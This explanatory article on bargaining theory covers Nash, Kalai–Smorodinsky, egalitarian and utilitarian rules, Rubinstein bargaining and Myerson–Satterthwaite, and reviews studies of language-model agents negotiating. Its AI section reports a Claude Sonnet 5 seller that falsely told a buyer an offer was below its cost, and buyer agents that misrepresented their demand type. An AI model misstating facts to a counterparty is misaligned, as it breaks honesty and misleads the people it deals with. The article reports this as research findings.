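Symmetry does much of the work here. Nash justified it as an assumption of equal bargaining skill, which is not the same as an equal moral claim. Without it, his other conditions allow a whole family of rules that maximise

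$$(u_A - d_A)^p\,(u_B - d_B)^{1-p},$$

where $p$, between 0 and 1, stands for A's bargaining power. On the first segment of the frontier, A then gets $100p$. A value of 0.5 gives the Nash solution, 0.41 the Kalai–Smorodinsky point, 0.33 the egalitarian one and 0.6 the utilitarian one. Whoever sets $p$ can get any of the four results.

Symmetry also depends only on utilities. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* retells a story about two holidaymakers with identical preferences. One finds $100, but only the other has the passport needed to exchange it. Nash's rule splits the money equally, though both might think the finder deserves more. The other three rules also use only utilities, so they can't take account of who found the money either.

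The Nash solution has better support as a prediction. Zeuthen's concession rule, for instance, moves agents towards it, because the rule always requires the agent whose offer has the smaller product to concede. In the earlier example, B had to concede because its offer of (35, 32.5) has a product of 1,137.5, against 1,200 for A's offer of (60, 20). Ariel Rubinstein's model of patient agents taking turns also leads to the Nash solution.

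The Nash solution's treatment of risk is harder to defend as fair. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union and a candidate country negotiating over a tariff $t$ between 0 and 1. The Union's utility is $1 - t$, the candidate's is $t$, and both get zero if the talks fail. The Nash solution is a tariff of one half. If the candidate becomes more risk-averse, so that its utility is $\sqrt{t}$, the tariff falls to one third. The candidate still wants the highest tariff it can get, but it gets less because it is less willing to risk losing the deal.

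The Institute for New Economic Thinking sees no obvious reason why a fair rule should reward the bolder party. An arbitrator who wants to be fair can't justify that reward by saying that cautious people do settle for less and that Nash was describing what rational bargainers can expect. Switching to Kalai–Smorodinsky wouldn't avoid the problem, because the tariff would still fall, to 0.38.

### When unused options matter

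Suppose A's warehouse holds only 8⅓ units in total. A can now get at most 50, by filling it with X. The Nash solution is still (50, 25), because that deal is still possible. A gets its ideal, while B gets only half of its own.

Nash's defence is that if both agents would call (50, 25) fair when they had more options, they should be willing to agree not to use the extra options. But 50 may have looked fair partly because A had a chance of getting 70. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces one of Nash's four axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives, with individual monotonicity. This requires that an agent never lose when more deals become possible, if the other agent's ideal stays the same. With the small warehouse, both ideals are 50, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks (33.3, 33.3).

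Nash's rule violates this condition. Suppose that, with the small warehouse, a new deal worth 40 to each agent becomes available. Both ideals are still 50, and for any given utility for B, A can get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution moves from (50, 25) to (40, 40), so A loses 10 points. If A is self-interested, it would try to keep the new deal from being considered. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, both agents would welcome the new deal, because each would go from 33.3 to 40.

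Kıbrıs's proof for Kalai–Smorodinsky adds deals to a small symmetric set, whereas Nash's proof removes deals from a large one. If the utilities in the original X and Y example are rescaled so that both ideals equal 1, the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal gives each agent 10/17. The proof starts with only that deal, no deal, the two deals that give one agent its ideal and the other nothing, and lotteries among them. Symmetry and efficiency select the 10/17 deal from this set. Adding all the other deals doesn't change either ideal, so the rule can't make either agent worse off. Since the 10/17 deal is still efficient, neither agent can gain unless the other loses, so both still get 10/17.

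*Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* notes that no rule can satisfy both independence and monotonicity along with Nash's other three conditions. The egalitarian solution satisfies both, but it is not scale invariant. As a compromise, *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) relaxes the independence condition and obtains a family of rules with Nash's at one extreme.

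Kalai–Smorodinsky has the opposite weakness, because an option that nobody uses can change the result. If A replaced its small warehouse with one that could hold everything, the solution would move from (33.3, 33.3) to (41.2, 29.4). A would gain almost 8 points, even though it would take only 6.86 units, which would have fitted in the old warehouse.

Defenders of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can point out that unused options matter only if they change an agent's ideal payoff. Rachmilevitch (2010), in *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, derives the rule using a restricted form of Nash's independence condition. Still, a single extra option can raise an agent's ideal payoff, so an agent has a reason to invent one if the other side can't check whether it exists.

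The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* cites a proof by Terje Lensberg that replaces the disputed axiom behind Nash's rule with a condition about groups. The condition is that if some of the parties pool what the rule gave them and apply the rule again among themselves, none of them ends up worse off. That would help keep an agreement among many agents from unravelling, but it adds little when there are only two.

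### Equal gains, but in whose units?

The egalitarian solution comes from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977). Its main advantage is strong monotonicity, meaning that no agent loses when more deals become possible. Kalai–Smorodinsky doesn't guarantee this. When A got the bigger warehouse, B's utility fell from 33.3 to 29.4, so B would have had a reason to oppose the bigger warehouse. Under the egalitarian rule, both agents get 33.3 with either warehouse.

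The egalitarian solution also gives the same result whether the agents negotiate in steps or all at once. Suppose that A and B first agree on how to divide the Y, then bargain over everything with that agreement as their new disagreement point. Under Nash's rule, they split the Y equally, which gives them (5, 10), and end at (42.5, 28.75) instead of the (50, 25) they would reach in a single negotiation. B therefore gains from negotiating the Y first. Under the egalitarian rule, the first step gives them (6.7, 6.7) and the second (33.3, 33.3), the same as in a single negotiation.

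To get these advantages, we give up scale invariance. If we triple all of B's utilities, the egalitarian solution becomes (60, 60) on the new scale. A now gets all the X, and B's utility on the original scale drops from 33.3 to 20. The utilitarian rule, by contrast, now gives B everything. So a self-interested B would understate its utilities to an egalitarian arbitrator and exaggerate them to a utilitarian one. Neither misreport would help B under Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky, which would pick the same divisions as before.

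Whether this objection rules out equal gains depends on what the utility numbers measure. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a split in bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules treat utilities as numbers with no meaning beyond one person's preferences, while the egalitarian and utilitarian rules treat them as something concrete, such as willingness to pay. Equal gains make sense if A's and B's numbers are amounts of money, but may mean nothing if the numbers come from two separately designed questionnaires.

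The Institute for New Economic Thinking argues that Nash's rule also compares people, because it weighs one person's percentage gain against another's. That is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't require a common unit, so an agent can't change the result by rescaling its numbers.

The egalitarian rule can also waste gains. If A's warehouse held only 5 units, A could get at most 30 points. B could then get 35 without lowering A's score, but the rule would limit B to 30. An arbitrator could let B keep the extra 5 points, but then strong monotonicity would fail. If A later got a bigger warehouse, both agents would get 33.3, so B's score would drop from 35 to 33.3.

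### The largest total

A selfish agent might accept the utilitarian rule if it didn't know which role it would play. An agent equally likely to be A or B would expect 40 points under the utilitarian rule, 37.5 under Nash, 35.3 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 33.3 under the egalitarian rule. The economist John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism with this kind of argument. The argument is less persuasive to an agent that knows it will always be B.

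Peitler has a different objection to the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. Suppose two agents are bargaining over one indivisible prize, and whoever doesn't get it gets nothing. Both rules prefer tossing a coin for the prize to giving it to either agent. Peitler holds that randomising can't make a rational choice strictly better. This requirement, along with other standard axioms, leads him to relative utilitarianism, which puts each agent's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 before adding them.

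In the X and Y example, relative utilitarianism also picks (60, 20), and it would do so even if we tripled B's utilities, so it avoids the scale problem. But many people would say that a coin toss is better than giving A the prize, because it gives both agents a chance. Peitler's requirement rules out that kind of fairness.

The plain utilitarian rule can also recommend a deal that one side will refuse. If B had an offer elsewhere worth 25, the rule would still pick (60, 20), and B would refuse it. The usual fix is to consider only individually rational deals, which give each side at least as much as it would get without an agreement. The rule would then pick (50, 25). *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* derives this restricted rule from a set of axioms. When the paper weakens one of them, the egalitarian rule is the only other rule that satisfies the axioms.

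Money can remove much of the conflict. With the payments we considered earlier, A and B could divide a surplus of 80 however they liked. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules would then all give each agent 40 and agree with the utilitarian rule about who takes which goods. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* illustrates this with tokens that Alice and Bob can cash in at different rates. If they apply the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to the tokens alone, they miss the gains from giving more tokens to the person with the better rate and having that person pay the other.

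### Who controls the disagreement point

Even with payments, the three rules that measure gains depend on what happens without a deal. An agent that can change this disagreement point can therefore change which outcome the rules select as fair, even when the possible deals stay the same.

Without payments, A might find an offer elsewhere worth 30. Alternatively, A might have no such offer but be able to make B lose 20 points if talks break down.

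| Rule | No deal gives (0, 0) | No deal gives (30, 0) | No deal gives (0, −20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (50, 25) | (60, 20) | (60, 20) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (41.2, 29.4) | (55.5, 22.3) | (46.7, 26.7) |
| Egalitarian | (33.3, 33.3) | (53.3, 23.3) | (46.7, 26.7) |
| Utilitarian | (60, 20) | (60, 20) | (60, 20) |

In the last column, A has made the no-deal outcome worse for B without improving its own, yet three of the four rules reward A because B's "gain" now includes escaping a loss that A created. The change doesn't affect the utilitarian rule, but the repaired version would be open to the same kind of influence, because a better outside offer for B can change which deals are eligible.

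The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* describes an asymmetric case used by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in which Luke and Matthew want the same resource. If Luke takes it all, his utility is 1 and Matthew's is 2/9. If Matthew takes it all, Luke's utility is 1/2 and Matthew's is 1. If both insist on having it, Luke gets 0 and Matthew gets 1/9, which is the worst result for Luke but not for Matthew.

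With that conflict as the disagreement point, Nash's rule gives Matthew 93% of the resource, the egalitarian rule 70% and Kalai–Smorodinsky 64%. But if a breakdown meant that both stood aside, with utilities of (1/6, 0), Nash's rule would give Matthew only 69%, so the choice of disagreement point matters almost as much here as the choice of rule.

Nash's 1950 paper rules out pressure from threats by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent. His later theory of variable threats drops that assumption. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes a procedure in which both players choose what they will do if talks fail, and their choices set the disagreement point. The coco and ROSE values are later attempts to deal with the problem of threats.

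A disagreement point can be unfair even when nobody has made a threat. The Institute for New Economic Thinking borrows an example from Sen, in which unemployed workers accept terrible wages because they would otherwise starve. Even a small wage is a large gain over starvation, so it can qualify as fair under a rule that measures gains from starvation, even if the employer did nothing to cause the unemployment.

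## Why self-interested agents miss efficient deals

Bargaining solutions assume that agents will reach the Pareto frontier. Purely self-interested agents sometimes do, and the clearest case is a game in which neither agent has private information.

### When self-interest is enough

Suppose that A and B can pay each other, so they have a surplus of 80 to divide. They take turns proposing a split, with no deadline, but a deal one round from now is worth only $\delta_A$ times as much to A as the same deal today, and $\delta_B$ times as much to B. Both know all of this. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) shows what two selfish players would do.

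Let $x$ be the fraction A keeps when A proposes, and $y$ the fraction B keeps when B proposes. If B refuses A's offer, it can get $y$ a round later, which is worth $\delta_B y$ now. A therefore offers B exactly that and keeps the rest, so $x = 1 - \delta_B y$. By the same reasoning, $y = 1 - \delta_A x$. Putting the second equation into the first gives

$$x = \frac{1 - \delta_B}{1 - \delta_A \delta_B}.$$

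If both discount factors are 0.9, then $x$ is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526. A proposes 42.1 for itself and 37.9 for B. B accepts at once, because refusing would bring it 42.1 a round later, which is worth 37.9 now.

Neither agent cares about efficiency, but they waste none of the surplus. Any delay would shrink it, so A has a selfish reason to make an acceptable first offer. Rubinstein showed that this is the only equilibrium in which neither agent relies on a threat it wouldn't want to carry out. For example, B could threaten to refuse anything below 60, but if A then offered 40, B would do better to take it.

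The deal can still be very uneven. If $\delta_A$ is 0.4 and $\delta_B$ is 0.9, A gets only 12.5 of the 80, even though it proposes first. Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost for each round instead of discounting. If the player who proposes first has the lower cost, it gets everything.

The same game shows why patient agents end up near the Nash solution. Without payments, A and B are back on the original X and Y frontier. If both discount factors stay at 0.9, A proposes (52.6, 23.7), while B would propose (47.4, 26.3). Each proposal gives the responder 90% of what it would get from its own proposal, so the two have the same product, about 1,247. The Nash solution has the largest product, so it must lie between them. With discount factors of 0.99, the proposals are (50.3, 24.9) and (49.7, 25.1), and they meet at (50, 25) as the discount factors approach 1.

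Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky proved the general result in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986). It holds whether the agents hurry because they are impatient or because the talks might break down, provided the utilities and the disagreement point match the reason for hurrying. When the agents differ in patience, the limit is a weighted version of Nash's rule. If A's gains lose value twice as fast as B's, A's bargaining power $p$ is one third, which happens to give the egalitarian deal, (33.3, 33.3).

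Even fully rational players with full information don't always reach agreement quickly. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995), the players' payoffs during the talks depend on how they treat each other, as when a union can either work or strike. As a result, some equilibria involve delay.

### Why private values get in the way

Usually each agent knows its own value and can only guess the other's. Suppose a seller's agent has one item to sell. Giving it up costs the seller between $0 and $100, and the item is worth an amount in the same range to the buyer. They should trade whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's cost.

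Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee this. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The two values are independent, and each agent knows only its own.
- Every value within each agent's range is possible, and the two ranges overlap, so neither agent can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile.
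- Both agents are risk-neutral and measure their gains in money.
- Neither takes part if it expects to lose by doing so, and no outsider adds money.

Myerson and Satterthwaite used a result called the revelation principle to prove their theorem for every bargaining game. For any game and any pair of equilibrium strategies, a trusted program could ask both agents for their values and then play those strategies on their behalf. If an agent could gain by misreporting its value to the program, it could also gain by playing differently in the original game, so the strategies would not be an equilibrium. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to consider procedures in which both agents report honestly.

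*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives a proof that shows why keeping both agents honest can take more money than the trade creates. The program can keep them honest by making sure that neither agent's report affects its own price. The buyer pays the cost that the seller reports, and the seller receives the value that the buyer reports. If the cost is $40 and the value is $70, the buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $70. A buyer who understated the value wouldn't pay any less and might lose a good trade. But each agent gains $30 from a trade that creates only $30 in total, so somebody else has to supply the other $30.

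The program can't recover the money by charging both agents a fee to take part, because a seller whose cost is close to $100 expects almost no gain and would refuse to pay. It can't exempt only those sellers, because the others would then claim to be among them. When the two ranges overlap only in part, fees can cover some of the shortfall but never all of it. A different scheme wouldn't help, because any procedure that keeps the agents honest and always makes the right trades gives each of them the same expected gain as this one, apart from a fixed fee or bonus.

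If all values between $0 and $100 are equally likely, the shortfall averages $16.67 per negotiation, as much as the trades are worth.

### What shading an offer costs

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple procedure in which the buyer and the seller submit sealed prices at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

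Honest prices would always produce the right trades, but honesty doesn't pay. With values spread evenly from $0 to $100, there is an equilibrium in which a seller with cost $c$ and a buyer with value $v$ name the prices

$$\text{ask} = 25 + \tfrac{2}{3}c, \qquad \text{bid} = 8\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}v.$$

A seller with a cost of $40 asks for $51.67. Against a buyer who bids in this way, an honest ask of $40 would sell the item 52.5% of the time, at an average profit of $8.75 per sale. The higher ask sells it only 35% of the time but doubles the average profit per sale to $17.50, so the seller earns more overall. If the buyer values the item at $60, it bids $48.33, and they miss a trade that would have created $20 of value.

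The buyer's bid meets the seller's ask only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25, a quarter of the range. The agents therefore trade in 9 out of 32 negotiations, although trade would be worthwhile in 16. They miss almost half of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so they still realise about 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other voluntary, unsubsidised procedure does better on average for these values. A fixed price of $50 that either side can refuse would realise 75% of the gains.

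A marketplace run for profit would do worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that a broker who controls the only channel for trade earns the most by allowing a trade only when the gap between the buyer's and seller's values is at least $50. The traders and the broker together then get half of the possible gains.

The 84% also depends on the agents' willingness to walk away. Ausubel and colleagues point out that, in 7 out of 32 negotiations, the sealed prices reveal a gain that is too small for the rules to allow a trade. Both agents then know that they could profit by talking again. But if they had expected to talk again, they would have chosen different prices. When both agents discount the future at the same rate, the theorem applies however many offers they exchange, though some of the loss then comes from delay instead of missed trades. Delay arises because an agent that claims to have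 little to gain may have to prove it by holding out.

### Where the theorem stops

If the seller's cost is never above $40 and the buyer's value is never below $60, both agents know that they should trade, and a fixed price of $50 is efficient. A fixed price can also be efficient when there are gaps in the ranges of possible costs and values. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4, the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade.

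The assumption about risk also matters. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that two parties with private information can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse. Competition helps too. Ausubel and colleagues cite a result that, in markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the loss shrinks roughly with the square of the number of traders, so doubling the traders cuts the loss to about a quarter. Even with only two traders, a fixed price can do reasonably well. McAfee's *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (2007) shows that the loss is at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

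The problem is worse when one side's information affects what the item is worth to the other. Suppose a used car is worth between $0 and $10,000 to its owner, with all values equally likely, and always worth 50% more to the buyer. Only the owner knows its condition. At a price of $6,000, only owners who value their cars below $6,000 would sell. Their cars are worth $3,000 to them on average, and so $4,500 to the buyer. The buyer would lose money on average at this price, and at every other price. Ausubel and colleagues show that no voluntary procedure can produce any trade here, even though both sides know the car is worth more to the buyer.

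### Demands that don't fit together

Agents can also lose a deal when they know each other's values perfectly. In the Nash demand game, A and B know they have 80 to divide, and each writes down a demand without seeing the other's. Both get what they asked for if the demands add up to 80 or less, and nothing otherwise.

Any two demands that add up to exactly 80 form an equilibrium. An agent that asked for more would lose the deal, and one that asked for less would give money away. The game has many efficient equilibria, and the agents have to guess which one they are in. If each asks for 56, expecting the other to ask for 24, their demands total 112 and both get nothing.

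Sometimes failed deals are part of the equilibrium. *Splitting a Pie* (Connell and Rasmusen, 2021) analyzes a version of the bargaining game in which two players share whatever they leave unclaimed in proportion to their demands. In one equilibrium, each player asks for 30% with probability 0.6 and 70% with probability 0.4. Either demand earns 42% on average, so neither player has a reason to change. But 16% of the time both ask for 70% and get nothing.

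Taking turns avoids this problem, because the responder sees the offer before answering it. The problem returns if the owners fix their programs' minimum demands before the talks begin, even if nobody makes a threat. The tough negotiator that could never reach a deal with its own copy had its minimum demand fixed in this way.

### Giving language models more information

If private information were the only obstacle, agents that knew each other's values should do better. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested this on ten language models. Copies of the same model played against each other, each instructed to maximise its own gain. The researchers kept the markets and rules the same and varied only what the agents knew about one another.

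They used three settings. In the trading game, two agents swapped goods without money. In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of one item. In the double auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was high enough. With partial information, agents in the trading game and the auction saw how the others' values ranked, and those in the bargaining game learned that a profitable price existed. With full information, they saw the exact numbers. These are some of the results for trading and auctions, as percentages of the largest possible total gain:

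| Setting | Model | Partial information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Trading | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Trading | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Trading | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

Full information lowered the auction gains of nine of the ten models. The sealed prices still ranked the traders well, and the resulting pairs could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains. But sellers in every model set their asks further above their costs, and buyers in nine of the ten bid further below their values, so many bids were lower than the asks. This closely resembles the demand game. A buyer who values an item at $70 and knows it costs the seller $30 may bid $40, while the seller,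 who knows the same, asks for $60. The losses were largest where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain, because both sides had the most room to demand too much.

The trading results are harder to interpret. Erdogan and colleagues attribute part of the decline to what they call extractive counteroffers, which raise the proposer's gain but lower both the other side's gain and the total compared with the previous offer.

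In one of their markets, A has 4 units of X and 1 of Y, and values each X at 45 and each Y at 55. B has 1 unit of X and 4 of Y, and values each X at 95 and each Y at 5. If A swaps its 4 units of X for B's 4 units of Y, A gains 40 and B gains 360, for a total of 400. If A instead offers only 1 unit of X for all 4 units of Y, A gains 175 and B gains 75. B might accept because it still does better than with no deal, but the total gain drops to 250.

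Full information makes extractive offers easier to find, because an agent can calculate how little the other would accept. In markets that gave B the better opportunity to extract, GPT-6 Sol's extractive counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation with full information. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the largest possible total, and A's fell by 22.5%.

However, a lower total doesn't necessarily mean that the agents missed an efficient deal. The extractive deal in the example is Pareto-efficient because A ends up with all of the good that it values more highly relative to B. B loses more than A gains, but without money B can't pay A to accept the deal with the larger total. A market designer might reasonably care about that loss, but it differs from the loss in an auction where the buyer and seller both end up with nothing.

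Extractive counteroffers don't always lower total gains. GPT-6 Luna made more of them with full information and still achieved higher gains. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, full information raised both agents' gains in every type of trading market, which is a Pareto improvement. In more complicated trades, with ten goods instead of two, nine of the ten models also achieved higher gains with full information than with partial information, and GPT-5.1 went from 63.8% to 80.4%.

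In the bargaining game, full information often made agreement more likely but the splits less even. When GPT-5.1's agents could exchange up to four messages, full information raised their agreement rate from 70% to 93.3% but lowered their average evenness score from 0.84 to 0.24. An equal split scores 1, and a 94–6 split scores roughly 0.24.

Game theory predicts uneven deals here. The agent that opened could also make the last offer, which the other could only accept or get nothing. Delay carried no penalty, so a fully informed and selfish opener should have taken nearly all of the gain, whatever the message limit. GPT-5.1 came close when only one offer was allowed. Its sellers got 97.3% of the gain when they opened and 0.4% when they responded. With six messages, most models moved towards an even split, but Grok 4.7's sellers still took 98.7% when they opened.

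One conversation shows how agents can miss a deal when their values are private. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 negotiated with a GPT-5.1 buyer whose value was 26.6, and neither knew the other's number. The buyer offered 25. The seller worked out in its private reasoning that accepting would earn it 2.6, but it told the buyer that 25 was below its cost and asked for 34. The buyer went up to 26, the seller refused, and both got nothing. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example doesn't establish an intent to deceive.

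The researchers also gave the information to a mediator, a third copy of the model instructed to maximise the total gain. Either agent could reject its proposal. With exact values, the mediator came close to the largest possible total, while agents negotiating directly did better with partial information. But the researchers gave the mediator the true values. An ordinary mediator would have to ask the agents, who might have reason to distort their answers.

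### A benchmark for bargaining with private information

Agents with private information can't always be efficient, so a fair test compares their results with what rational agents could achieve in the same position. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, made this comparison for a supply contract. A buyer and a seller negotiate how many units the buyer will order and how much it will pay in total. Each unit costs the seller 30 and retails for 60. Only the buyer knows whether it faces high demand, averaging 80 units, or low demand, averaging 40.

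Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. The agents alternated offers for up to ten rounds, and their prompts included both sides' discount factors. In the main experiment, copies of each model played each other 15 times under each of 16 conditions, for 2,160 negotiations in total. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best offers given its beliefs about the other and updates those beliefs as offers arrive.

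| | Language models | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible surplus, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of the possible surplus, after discounting | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The benchmark can reach 100% without contradicting Myerson and Satterthwaite, because both sides know that a profitable contract exists at either level of demand. Private information therefore didn't force the models to lose surplus.

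Part of the delay came from poor opening offers. At these prices, the best order equals the buyer's average demand, so the seller should aim for 80 units with a high-demand buyer and 40 with a low-demand one. Sellers that made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, which suits neither type. In the benchmark, the seller starts with an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, so the buyer's answer reveals its type. Some high-demand buyers also pretended to be low-demand ones, presumably to get better terms.

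Stronger models found better contracts but took more rounds. The flagship models captured 98.9% of the surplus in 3.25 rounds, and the weakest tier captured 91.0% in 2.75. After discounting for delay, the two were almost level, at 65.3% and 65.4%. Liang and Xu treat the discount factors as a stress test, since a round between language models takes only seconds. If the principals lose nothing by waiting, the undiscounted figure of 95.4% is the better measure.

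In 19.2% of the weakest tier's negotiations, one side also accepted a contract that would lose it money, although the prompts told it to refuse such deals. The flagship models never did this in the main experiment. Most of these losses fell on buyers that agreed to pay more than their expected revenue. A contract that loses one side money isn't individually rational, so a high agreement rate can hide failures of self-interest as well as failures of cooperation.

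The models also exploited patience less than theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer got 40.2% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in the benchmark. When the buyer was much more patient, it got 70.9%, compared with about 91% in the benchmark.

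## How efficiently and evenly language-model agents bargain

Language models usually reach a deal even without training in bargaining, as they did in the supply-contract experiment. But the deal can fall well short of the Pareto frontier or give one side almost all of the gain, so researchers need to measure agreement, efficiency and the split separately.

### Contracts with several terms

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, tested five models on AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 negotiations over online purchases, food deliveries, taxi rides and apartment rentals. The agents negotiate the price along with other terms, such as delivery time, return policy or lease length. They take turns sending a message with a complete contract, for up to 20 rounds, and reach a deal once both propose the same one. Neither agent knows how much the other cares about each term.

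Every preference has a value in money. If $p$ is the price and $T$ stands for all the other terms, the buyer's and seller's utilities are

$$U_b = V - p + b(T), \qquad U_s = p - C + s(T).$$

Here $V$ is what the product is worth to the buyer before counting the other terms, $C$ is what it costs the seller, and $b(T)$ and $s(T)$ are what the terms add or take away for each side. The price cancels when we add the two utilities, so the agents can only increase the surplus by choosing better terms. The largest possible surplus is

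$$Z_{\max} = V - C + \max_T\,[\,b(T) + s(T)\,].$$

Suppose an apartment is worth $2,000 a month to a tenant and costs the landlord $1,500, and the lease can run for 6 to 12 months. Each month of commitment is as bad for the tenant as paying $10 more in rent, and as good for the landlord as receiving $25 more. At a rent of $1,750 with a 6-month lease, the tenant gains $190 and the landlord $400. If they switch to 12 months and cut the rent to $1,650, the gains rise to $230 and $450, for a total of $680, the most they can create. Since each extra dollar of rent only moves a dollar from the tenant to the landlord, any contract that creates less than $680 is inefficient.

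Liu and colleagues divide each side's utility by $Z_{\max}$, which gives two shares, $r_b$ and $r_s$, that add up to 1 on the frontier. With their settings, a deal reached in round $t$ scores

$$0.99^{\,t-1}\,(20 + 320\,r_b r_s).$$

A deal scores 100 only if the agents create the whole surplus, split it equally and agree in the first round. A low score alone doesn't show whether they wasted surplus, split it unevenly or agreed late. An efficient contract that gives one side 90% of the surplus scores 48.8 in the first round, and so does a contract that gives each side 30% and wastes 40%.

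Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best average score, 42.3. Liu and colleagues also published separate measures, which count a negotiation as zero if it fails or produces a contract that leaves one side worse off than no deal:

| Model | Ran out of time | Share of possible surplus created | Share that went to the side with less | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 54% | 14.8% | 42.3 |
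| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 41% | 11.9% | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 43% | 12.6% | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.7% | 35% | 8.3% | 25.1 |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 29% | 8.5% | 22.9 |

When the agents agreed, their contracts created from 57% (InternVL3) to 67% (Gemini) of the possible surplus. These figures are well above the ones in the table. Timeouts explain little of the gap, because the agents rarely ran out of time. The rest presumably comes from contracts that would have left one side worse off than no deal.

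Few contracts were both efficient and balanced. Claude came within 5 percentage points of the frontier in 21.2% of its agreed contracts, more than any other model, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. But only 8.5% of Claude's contracts and 8.1% of GPT-5.4's were also balanced, and no model got above 8.9%. The balance test was lenient, allowing splits as uneven as 72–28 on the frontier.

Models seem to bargain much worse when they have more to settle. In the disclosure experiments, for example, GPT-5.1 did much worse when it traded ten goods instead of two.

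Adding more buyers or sellers lowered the average AgenticPay score from 36.4 to 30.7. Some of that drop may come from agents choosing poorly matched partners, since Liu and colleagues compare every contract in these markets with the surplus the best-matched pair could have created.

Before each message, the agents wrote private notes estimating the other side's limit price and tactics. Without the notes, Qwen3-VL's score fell by 3.5 points with one buyer and one seller and by 5.7 points in larger markets. Liu and colleagues tried a more elaborate simulation of the opponent on 32 of the tasks, but it added only 1.4 points.

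### Knowing what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) had a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model, colour and warranty. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, and their preferences changed at random from one negotiation to the next. In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

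In the results below, an agent's utility is 0 for no deal and 1 for its ideal contract. Each row covers 100 negotiations, and the utilities are averages over those that ended in a deal.

| Who had the list | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

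When the seller knew what the buyer wanted, the buyer's utility rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044, although a self-interested seller should do better with that knowledge. The buyer's rise is too large to attribute to chance, but the seller's fall is less certain.

These averages exclude failed talks. If they count as zero for both sides, informing only the seller barely changes the buyer's average, from 0.57 to 0.56, but lowers the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31. The agents had little reason to walk away, because Cosentino and colleagues set each side's disagreement utility to the value of its worst possible contract.

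The agents did take in the information. The researchers used a language model to extract the agents' beliefs about each other from their private reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the informed buyers' beliefs matched one of the seller's five main priorities. Informed sellers brought the buyer's priorities into their reasoning more slowly.

The agents mostly failed to ask for something in return for their concessions. When an agent made a concession, the same offer usually left it no better off, or worse off, on its own top priorities. Sellers tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers held back what they thought the seller wanted. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the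 same price as those who didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

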